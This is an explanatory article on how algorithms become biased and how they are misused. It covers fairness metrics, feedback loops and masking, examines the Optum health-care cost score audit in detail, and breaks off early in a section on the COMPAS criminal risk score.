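# How biased algorithms and their malicious use harm people: nine documented cases

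## How an algorithm becomes biased, and what counts as malicious use

An algorithm is biased when it systematically treats some groups of people worse than others, or makes more errors about them. Hospitals, courts, employers, police forces and welfare offices use software to score or sort people, so bias in that software can deprive someone of medical care, a job or their liberty. Documented cases range from a health-care score that predicted patients' medical costs instead of how ill they were to a surveillance system in Xinjiang, in western China, aimed at one ethnic group.

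Friedman and Nissenbaum (1996) divided algorithmic bias into three kinds, according to Abeba Birhane's entry on the subject in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises only once people use a system. In statistics, the word has a narrower meaning. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes statistical bias as an effect that systematically distorts a result, unlike random errors, which balance out on average. A system free of statistical bias can still do harm, because it can accurately predict conditions that past discrimination produced.

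### From records to a score

A hypothetical lender wants a computer to help decide who gets a small loan. (Every number about the lender below is also invented.) It has records of past borrowers' income, address and employment, and of whether each one repaid. These records are the training data, the examples from which a model learns patterns. The recorded outcome, "defaulted" or "repaid", is the label. A learning program searches for the combination of details that best predicts the label. The resulting model gives each new applicant a score, an estimated probability of default. The lender then picks a threshold and refuses everyone who scores above it.

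If hardly any of the past borrowers were recent immigrants, the model's predictions about recent immigrants will be worse because it has few examples to learn from. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this representation bias. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures that researchers use to train image software. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them did worse at recognising, for instance, a bridegroom in pictures from Pakistan or India. Even when a sample accurately reflects the population, a model can perform badly for a group that makes up 5% of it, because 5% of the examples may be too few.

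Adding more examples does not remove bias when the examples reflect past discrimination. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained this problem to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions will reject them too, because it has only those examples to learn from. Accurate records can also produce bias. If our lender's staff used to charge one neighbourhood higher interest, more people there will have defaulted, and the model will correctly learn that the neighbourhood is a bad risk. This is what Friedman and Nissenbaum call preexisting bias.

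The label can also measure the wrong thing. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. The first builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The second builds a model that rates job candidates and finds that it rates women poorly. Collecting more examples of women does not help him, because his labels are ratings from human assessors who marked women down. The ratings are a proxy for ability, which means a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. Other common proxies are arrests for crime and painkiller prescriptions for pain. At the lender, "defaulted" may mean that a branch sent the account to debt collectors. If some branches do so after thirty days and others after ninety, the label partly records which branch a person used.

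A detail that helps an employer make predictions can also indicate a person's race. Evolv, a company that sold software for predicting which employees would quit, found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors. Because American cities are segregated by race, that distance can also be a fairly good indicator of race, so Evolv stopped using it. Barocas and Selbst, who describe the case, see no obvious rule for how closely a useful detail may track race before an employer should give it up. Bias can also arise when the information is too coarse. An employer who relies on the reputation of a candidate's university will overlook able people who went elsewhere, and members of some minorities are more likely to be among them. Employers have an incentive to rely on reputation anyway, because it is free and finding out more about those candidates costs money.

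Bias can also come from the objective, the quantity that the builders want the system to predict well or to maximise. A common choice is overall accuracy, which can favour the majority on its own. Suppose 95% of a lender's borrowers belong to a large group and 5% to a small one. A model that is correct for 90% of the large group and 50% of the small group is correct for 88% of borrowers overall. A second model, correct for 88% of the large group and 80% of the small one, scores 87.6%. A program that selects for overall accuracy alone will pick the first model, even though it is wrong for half of the small group.

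An objective can also reward harm directly. If the lender earns more from late fees than from interest and asks for a model that maximises income, the model will favour people who keep falling behind on their payments. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incidents from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a milder case at Starbucks. The coffee chain's scheduling software saved money by matching shifts to predicted customer numbers, but staff got short notice and their weekly hours varied widely. Hoffmann thinks it unlikely that the company wanted to cause hardship. The company had left workers' need for a steady income out of the software's objective.

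### The threshold and its errors

The model gives only a probability that an applicant will default, so somebody has to choose the threshold for refusing a loan. With a low threshold, the lender refuses many people who would have repaid, and with a high one, it lends to many who will not. The system can be fair by one measure of the outcome and unfair by another. The table shows the results of our lender's score for two groups. For simplicity, each score is either high or low, and the lender refuses everyone with a high score.

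| Invented counts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
| High score: refused | 200 | 600 |
| Would default, among those refused | 120 (60%) | 360 (60%) |
| Low score: accepted | 800 | 400 |
| Would default, among those accepted | 80 (10%) | 40 (10%) |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 (10%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 80 of 200 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

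The base rate is how common the predicted outcome is in a group, here 20% in Group A and 40% in the other group. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not be. In Group A, the lender refuses 80 of the 800 people who would have repaid. The false negative rate is the share of people not flagged among those who should be. In Group A, 80 of the 200 people who would default get a loan anyway. Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in every group. The invented score is calibrated because a high score means a 60% chance of default in both groups and a low score means 10%.

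So the lender can truthfully say that its score means the same thing for everyone, even though the system wrongly refuses reliable applicants in Group B four times as often as reliable applicants in Group A. Both facts follow from the same counts, and the conflict between them is central to the dispute over risk scores for criminal defendants. Some methods equalise the false positive rates by setting a different threshold for each group. More data will not settle whether to do that, because it is a judgement about which mistakes matter most and who should bear them.

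The table also shows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. A real lender never has this number, because nobody can observe whether people would have repaid loans they never got.

### People and feedback after the score

Often a person makes the final decision after seeing the score, and organisations tend to present this person as the safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), also from CSET, explains why this safeguard can fail. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone follows a wrong instruction. The paper's example of how far this can go did not involve AI. The UK Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system, and as a result 736 sub-postmasters were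 wrongfully prosecuted.

Hoffmann describes how the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English test in someone else's place. Immigrants to Britain could use the test to prove their English. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings, which should itself have been a warning. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and they still did so for more than half of the flagged tests. The British government then cancelled visas and began deportations. Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' decisions to automation bias, but this is an inference, since it is unclear what training they had.

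Experiments provide stronger evidence. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures automation bias by how often participants agree with the AI's recommendation. But participants could also have reached the same view themselves, so it helps to know what people choose without AI. In an experiment cited in *BiasLab* (2026), people without AI help chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates, while people given recommendations by a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. People do not inevitably defer to AI, however. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a working recruitment platform. Human recruiters drew up lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more.

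A person may also follow a score for sensible reasons. Some US doctors rely heavily on NarxCare, a tool that rates a patient's risk of misusing opioids, because they fear losing their licences if they appear to prescribe too freely. Hoffmann reports that patients in real pain have had trouble getting medicine as a result. Training the doctors to be more sceptical of software would not remove that fear.

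Decisions then feed back into the data. The lender learns whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so a group that it wrongly refuses gets no chance to show that it would have repaid. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how far such a loop can go, using two districts, one police officer, and an urn. The urn holds a ball for every crime on record, with a different colour for each district. Every morning, a ball is drawn at random to decide where the officer goes, then put back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. Crime in the other district adds no ball that day.

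If the two districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls that were in the urn at the start, and the records never reveal that the districts are alike. If the rates differ at all, things get worse. Write n for the number of balls and λ for the true crime rate of each district. The chance that the next new ball belongs to district A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B).

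The district with the higher crime rate therefore tends to gain slightly more than its current share of patrols each time, and these gains compound. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the second district ends up with all the patrols, although a fair division would send 48% of them to the first. Calls from residents reduce the effect because they produce records from places with no officer present. When these reports carry half the weight in the data, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the first district 46% of the patrols. Its share falls to 38% when they carry a tenth of the weight, and to 9% when they carry a hundredth.

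This model is deliberately simple and makes the generous assumption that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues built on a simulation by Lum and Isaac (2016), who applied the method of PredPol, a commercial policing program, to drug crime in Oakland and found that the predictions drifted away from the true rates in the same way. The urn result is a mathematical proof about a model and the Oakland result is a simulation, so they show that the loop can run away, but not how often it has done so in a working police force.

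### Four relations between bias and intent

Everything described so far could happen at a lender where everyone means well, but a bigot could also produce the same 40% and 10% in the table. The two cases differ in what people knew and wanted, so it is useful to distinguish four situations.

Sometimes the organisations that use or supply an algorithm don't notice its bias. A Medicaid programme in Arkansas (Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes) used an algorithm to set hours of home care for disabled people. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of the people in the programme. Hoffmann reports that neither the agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. People had been complaining about the cuts for some time before that.

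Other cases involve knowing use, in which people continue to use a system after learning, from a complaint, an audit or their own tests, that it is biased. Evolv, by contrast, dropped a variable after discovering that it could stand in for race. A company that made the same discovery and kept the variable might have a defence, for example that the prediction was accurate and the job required it, but it could no longer plead ignorance. Unnoticed bias can thus become knowing use without any change to the system's code, once the people in charge learn of the bias.

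Bias can also be deliberate, as when shops or search engines skew their rankings for commercial gain. Hoffmann lists accusations that the online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India rigged their rankings in favour of their own products. Malicious deployment means using a system to harm, persecute or deceive people. It does not depend on unequal error rates, since a system that a government uses to hunt down members of a minority does more damage the more accurate it is.

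Finally, outsiders can exploit a system built for a harmless purpose. TikTok's software sometimes removes a video once enough users have reported it, whether or not it breaks a rule, and right-wing trolls used this to get posts by minority creators taken down. Antisemitic groups manipulated Google's image search by labelling pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", a product that does not exist, so that anyone who searched for the phrase saw the ovens first. Outsiders can also plant material in the data a model learns from, a practice known as data poisoning.

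### Masking

A decision-maker who wants to discriminate can hide it behind a model, a practice known as masking. Barocas and Selbst (2016) made masking part of the legal debate in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, having described it briefly to the employment commission the year before. An employer who may not ask about race can search the data for innocent-looking details that reveal it, then base hiring on those details, so that race appears nowhere in the model. *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination* correctly blames conscious prejudice for both the decision to infer who belongs to a group and the decision to disadvantage them, and treats data mining as only the tool. The same person can also use every point of entry described above, for example by choosing a label because it will mark a group down, sampling that group thinly, or setting the threshold where it will disadvantage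 them.

Barocas and Selbst nevertheless considered masking a lesser worry than unintentional bias. They argued that employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer gains little from such a costly and complicated disguise, while unintended bias is likely to be far more common and easier to overlook. That was a reasonable judgment about American employers in 2015, but it assumes that the disguise is expensive and that the people using it fear a lawsuit. The first assumption is much weaker when anyone can rent a capable model. The number of known cases can't show how common masking is, because successful masking goes undetected. Opacity also makes masking easier to hide. Several US agencies warned in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that sometimes even a tool's developer doesn't understand its workings well enough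 to know whether it is fair.

### Why "malicious" is disputed, and what would prove it

Hoffmann's CSET study sorts AI harm into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. It draws on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, where developers build a system for a harmful purpose; misuse, where a user puts a system to a harmful use its developers did not intend; and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, which include errors and biased output; failures of human oversight, which include cases such as the English test; and integration harm, where a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used, as with the Starbucks schedules.

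In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, far more than to any other mechanism, and found that most incidents were unintentional. The second finding partly reflects how she classified intent. She regards it as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm in the middle, and counts doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The incidents classed as unintentional could therefore include many cases of knowing use. In another 48 incidents, she could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary model or built a harmful one. The database also depends on press reports, which favour spectacular incidents.

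She also concludes that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to how capable a model is. Much of the damage came from narrow, single-purpose tools, which rules limited to the most powerful models would not cover. She bases this conclusion on many examples, not a calculated correlation. The examples are a convincing warning against ignoring simple systems, but they are little help in predicting what harm people might do with much stronger models.

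People disagree about the word "malicious" partly because they disagree about which harms are legitimate. Hoffmann's harm by design includes weapons that an army may lawfully use against enemy soldiers, so an intention to harm does not by itself make a use malicious. A government that watches a minority will call it policing. People also disagree about the word "bias". Birhane reports the criticism that it is an abstract, comfortable term that makes the products of an oppressive system look like technical accidents. Bano and Zowghi (2026), who found a diversity or inclusion issue in almost half of the AI incidents they reviewed, stress that people decide what a system may generate and how a company responds to complaints. Those people are responsible for their decisions, but this does not establish malice, because people also make such decisions carelessly.

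American law has long drawn a similar distinction. Schwartz and colleagues define disparate treatment as treating someone less favourably than others in a similar position because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact is unjustified disadvantage to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, and it requires no proof of intent. In hiring, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Our lender accepts 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B, so an employer with those figures would fall well below that threshold. The employer could still argue that the model predicts something the job requires, and the other side could point to an alternative that discriminates less. Such a case can end without anyone establishing what the employer wanted, which is one reason the public record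 on intent is so thin.

Evidence of intent must come from sources other than error rates. The strongest evidence is a document or software rule that names the group as the target. The next strongest is a set of dated records showing a test that revealed the disparity, a warning that reached someone with the power to act, and a decision to continue. These records are stronger evidence if a fairer version that worked as well was available, and stronger still if somebody changed the label or threshold in a way that made the disparity worse. Hoffmann notes that outsiders can rarely see how developers and users reached their decisions, so such records usually become public only through lawsuits, leaks and official inquiries.

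## A health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many hospitals and insurers in the United States run care management programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to help choose who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used of these tools. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. They traced the bias to the model being trained to predict what patients would cost, while health systems used it as if it predicted how ill they would be.

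The audit does not name the product. Healthcare Finance News reported that the product came from Optum, the business services arm of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, and the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* identified it as Impact Pro.

### How the score chose patients

The model used patients' insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. The claims data included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed past costs. Optum left race out of the model. The health system in the audit ranked its patients by score and automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their primary care doctors and asked whether the programme would help.

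This procedure assumes that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, and that future cost is a good measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the second assumption. They obtained the scores, the inputs and the later medical records of primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. Outside researchers rarely get this much data. They usually see only a commercial model's output and have to guess why it treats groups differently.

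At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and white patients $34,059. At the median score, the figures were $5,147 and $4,995. So the score was calibrated for cost but not for illness, which was what the programme was meant to manage. Anyone who checked only the model's cost predictions would have found little wrong, and the industry did check such models that way. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms,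 including this one, by how well they predicted cost.

Both findings can be true because Black patients generated less spending than equally ill white patients. The difference averaged $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic conditions and $1,144 among people with the same specific conditions. Comparing average spending alone would have hidden this gap, because the hospital's Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540). Their care also involved less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

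Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty accounts for some of it, since people with inflexible jobs, young children or no car find it harder to see a doctor. They also point to mistrust and to discrimination by doctors. They cite an experiment that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white primary care doctor, in which those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The audit does not establish how much each cause contributes. The cause makes little difference to the score, because a patient who gets less care has lower recorded costs whatever the reason. This is also why leaving race out of the inputs did not prevent the bias.

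In a hypothetical example, two women, one white and one Black, have the same four chronic conditions, and the cut-off for automatic selection is a predicted cost of $20,000. The white woman sees her specialists regularly, and the model predicts from her claims that she will cost $20,900 next year. The Black woman has trouble getting time off work and has missed several appointments, so the model predicts $19,099. The $1,801 difference between the predictions is the average from the audit, and the other figures are invented. The health system automatically selects the white woman, while the Black woman's doctor gets a prompt and may or may not put her forward. Both predictions could be exactly right. If each further chronic condition adds about $2,000 a year, the Black woman will pass the cut-off only when she develops a fifth.

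Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much this changed who was selected. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. At the 97th percentile, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model would not necessarily close this whole gap, because the simulation used the number of chronic conditions that patients actually had, which no model can predict with certainty a year ahead.

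### Doctors, deaths and the figure of 200 million

Doctors decided whether to enrol most of the patients the score flagged, so they could have corrected its bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. To measure the doctors' effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated an enrolment that picked patients at random within each band of scores, in the same proportions as the real one, and the resulting group was 18.3% Black. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised the share to 26.9%, and using predicted health alone instead of the cost score would have raised it to 29.2%. The doctors therefore undid only a small part of the bias, although administrative factors, such as which clinic a patient attended, also affected who enrolled.

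The audit did not measure deaths or injuries. It applied the results of other medical studies to the hospital's readings and found that the differences in blood pressure and blood sugar between Black and white patients with equal scores imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Those percentages indicate how much sicker the Black patients were, but they don't measure how many people died because they were passed over based on their scores.

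The harm also depends on whether the programmes work. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) describes contradictory evidence from randomised trials. Some found large reductions in emergency visits and hospital stays, but a well-known trial of the Camden Coalition's programme found none. Sick patients who missed a place lost extra attention from nurses and doctors, but it is less clear how much their health suffered as a result.

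The figure of 200 million people often cited in this case is an industry estimate of how many Americans all tools of this type score each year. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) gave 100 million for Optum's algorithm alone. Both are counts of people scored, and nobody has counted the people who lost a place. The detailed results come from one hospital, but the manufacturer later found the bias in its own national data, which is better evidence that it was widespread.

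### What happened with other labels

To test whether the label was responsible, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's records, using the same method for each and leaving out race. One predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table shows the results for the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, among patients whose records were not used in training.

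| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The model became worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much of the avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%). Care management mainly works by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it can increase spending on primary care, so total cost was a poor label even for a manager who cared only about money. The model trained on avoidable costs found more of those costs, more illness and more Black patients than the model trained on total costs.

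Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tested a change to the algorithm. They kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. In this trial, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758 conditions. They hoped to include the change in a later version of the product.

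Several of the same researchers later concluded that this kind of mistake is common. In Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), they report finding far more algorithms aimed at the wrong target than algorithms that simply perform badly for one group. This judgement comes from their own work with health-care organisations, not from a survey. Other proxies can mislead in the same way, such as arrests in a criminal risk score or clicks on a social network.

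A poor label also changes which inputs a model should have. Engineers often assume that more information can only help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this can be false when the label differs systematically from the outcome of interest. Write Y for the true outcome (illness), Y′ for the label (cost), X for the details already in the model and Z for an extra detail, such as last year's spending. Suppose that

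E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] > 0 and E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] ≤ 0.

If, among patients with the same X, those with a higher Z tend to cost more but are on average no sicker, then adding Z improves the prediction of cost and worsens the prediction of illness. The proof of this version covers models that are linear in Z. Past spending may well be such a Z. Of two patients with identical diagnoses, the one who spent more last year will probably spend more next year too, perhaps because she lives near a good hospital.

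Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic copy of the audit's data that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential records. One model had 150 inputs, and the other had 128 because it left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. A health system that has only cost data could therefore reduce the bias by removing some of the model's inputs, though a better label is the more direct remedy.

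Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, looked for a way to spot a bad label early. Their method estimates how many examples a neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's records. If this number differs greatly between the Black and white patients whom a label marks as high-risk, they are probably different kinds of patient. With only 1,024 patients from the same case, the difference was clear when the label was total costs or avoidable costs, but could not be distinguished from zero when the label was chronic conditions. All three labels had similar predictive power for both races, so the usual check for equal accuracy would have missed the problem. The method can show that two groups differ, but someone still has to decide which label comes closest to medical need.

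### Optum's reply

Optum accepted the numbers but, in a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database, called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. UnitedHealth told the Star Tribune that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do".

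The point about doctors is fair in principle, but the enrolment figures show that their judgement made little difference at this hospital. The model did what it was designed to do, but Optum sold it as more than a way to forecast bills. Optum's undated product page, *Impact Pro for analyzing future health risk*, promotes the software as a way to "identify individuals who will benefit most from population health management programs". The health systems share the responsibility, since they set the cut-offs and could have asked what the score measured.

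None of this suggests that anyone wanted to disadvantage Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues describe predicting cost as a reasonable choice, partly because the programmes are meant to save money, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies made the same choice. But the bias was foreseeable, because researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. After the audit, Optum knew about the bias, and so did customers who had read about it. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. A health system that kept ranking patients by the original score after that, without checking it, would be a case of knowing use.

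### Whether programmes still rank patients by cost

Some health programmes almost certainly use scores that predict cost. Sheth and colleagues write in their April 2026 paper that Medicaid programmes typically choose patients with scores that predict either future cost or future use of hospitals and emergency departments. The California Department of Health Care Services, in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document Summary* (2025), complains that the tools used across the state's Medicaid system focus narrowly on cost or utilisation, and that many are proprietary. Both descriptions are general and give no count of programmes or patients. A score based on hospital use may have much the same flaw as one based on cost, since people who have trouble getting care may use less of it.

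California's replacement predicts harmful events, such as hospital admissions and drug overdoses, and whether people will miss care they need. The *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2026) explains that older models can make people with unmet needs look "low risk" because those people rarely see a doctor. The state developed the main models on the records of more than 15 million people. It also checks recall, the share of people with a bad outcome whom the model flagged in advance. It aims to keep each group's recall within 80% of the state average, and the chosen thresholds met that standard in all but one subgroup of adults and one of children.

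However, overall recall is low. Among adults, the high-risk tier includes only 23% of those who go on to have one of the listed outcomes, partly because California limits the tier to about 10% of members. Equal recall at that level still means that most of these people are missed in every group. According to the December 2025 summary, health plans would have to assess high-risk members from July 2026 at the earliest, but the April 2026 document listed formal adoption as still undecided. Maryland has also moved away from total cost. The Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) describes a model for the state's primary care programme that uses federal definitions of preventable hospital admissions.

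Sheth and colleagues question the other assumption behind these programmes, that the patients at highest risk benefit most. A comatose patient on a ventilator will be very expensive, but a community health worker can do little for her. Someone who has just started insulin and whose insurer has refused to pay for it may need only a few phone calls. The study followed 9,266 high-risk Medicaid patients in Washington State. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while another switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce their hospital use. The two methods agreed on only about a fifth of the patients in the top third. After the switch, hospital and emergency visits were lower by 92 per 1,000 patient-months, against an expected 188, and were lower among Black, Hispanic and white patients alike.

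Halving hospital use by reordering a call list would be remarkable, but there are reasons for caution. The clinics were not randomly assigned, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that provides the care. Only 31% of the patients ever took part. Their reported drop of 208 visits per 1,000 patient-months would produce a drop of about 64 across the whole group, not 92. The label is still a count of hospital visits, so a model like this could also overlook a patient who stays away from hospital when she needs it, because she has no visits to prevent.

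### Repairing a payment formula

Sometimes cost is the natural thing to predict. Medicare, the public insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, pays private insurers a fixed sum for each person they cover, adjusted by a formula that predicts spending from age, sex and diagnoses. The formula affects how much money is available for patients' care and which patients insurers find profitable, though it doesn't select patients for treatment. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Reitsma, McGuire and Rose, 2025) tested whether the formula could direct more money to minority groups without becoming less accurate at predicting spending. The study used the records of 4.4 million people in traditional Medicare, where the government pays for each service.

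The existing type of formula already predicts more than Medicare spends on Black beneficiaries, by an average of $691 a year. It predicts $1,088 too much for Hispanic beneficiaries and $448 too little for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Medicare's spending on Black beneficiaries is low partly because they have trouble getting care, so the $691 doesn't show that they are overfunded. Reitsma and colleagues therefore estimated what each group would cost if its members used care the way white beneficiaries of the same age, sex, county, disability history and number of diagnoses do. This added $518 for Black beneficiaries, putting the target $1,209 above observed spending. The additions for other groups ranged from $300 to $604.

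They tried two ways of reaching the targets. The simpler method, postprocessing, adds a fixed amount to the prediction for everyone in a minority group and subtracts a fixed amount for each white beneficiary, so that the total stays the same. The other, constrained regression, recalculates how much the formula pays for each medical condition. It finds the best overall fit to spending that brings each group's average payment to its target and leaves total payments unchanged. The resulting formula does not use race. Payments rise for conditions that are more common among minority patients, including for white patients who have those conditions. Constrained regression also generally sent more money to people in poorer counties than postprocessing did.

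Neither method reduced accuracy much. The original formula explained 12.7% of the variation in spending, and every alternative came within 0.1 percentage points of that. The average error, originally $8,359, rose by at most $21. Because the errors were already so large, a formula can move money between groups without noticeably worsening the fit.

This is good evidence that a fairer formula is mathematically possible. But the study did not follow patients to see whether they got better care, and insurers could keep the extra money or find new ways to attract profitable customers. The targets may also be too low because they depend on recorded diagnoses, so the formula counts a patient with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy.

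## A risk score for criminal defendants and the dispute over fairness

American judges who decide on bail, sentences and parole want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but the risk scores many of them consult predict something easier to record, usually a new arrest. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that the people COMPAS flagged reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both statements are true, and researchers soon proved that hardly any score can make both rates equal across races.

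### What COMPAS predicts and how courts use it

Defendants answer 137 questions after their arrest. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, these include whether their parents were ever in jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. Equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that most of the answers are used to identify needs, not to calculate the risk score. The score depends largely on criminal history, but the company keeps the exact weights secret. Scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Such tools leave out race, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on risk scores and judges. But they usually include age, and Black defendants in the United States tend to be younger than white ones.

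Northpointe's guide for users says that the main score predicts a new offence within two years. When the company tested the score, it counted arrests that led to a charge as new offences, so a person who committed a crime but was not arrested was counted as not having reoffended.

Broward County in Florida mainly uses COMPAS to decide which defendants to release before trial. Wisconsin's prison and probation department adopted it statewide in 2012, and judges also received the scores at sentencing. One defendant challenged this in the Wisconsin Supreme Court case *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The report with his scores included a warning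 that they were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge cited them among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to eleven years, six of them in confinement.

The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge said it would have been the same without the score. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS as long as the score does not decide the matter. It also required every report with a COMPAS score to include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk. A Wisconsin judge who relies on the score today has therefore read a warning about race. Whether this is knowing use of a biased algorithm depends on whether the score is biased,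 which ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about.

### ProPublica's count

The journalists used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept only the people assessed before trial and used court and jail records to find out what happened to them. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports error rates for the 7,214 defendants with at least two years of records. The journalists counted defendants with medium or high scores as flagged, because Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in those scores than in low ones.

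| Broward County | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
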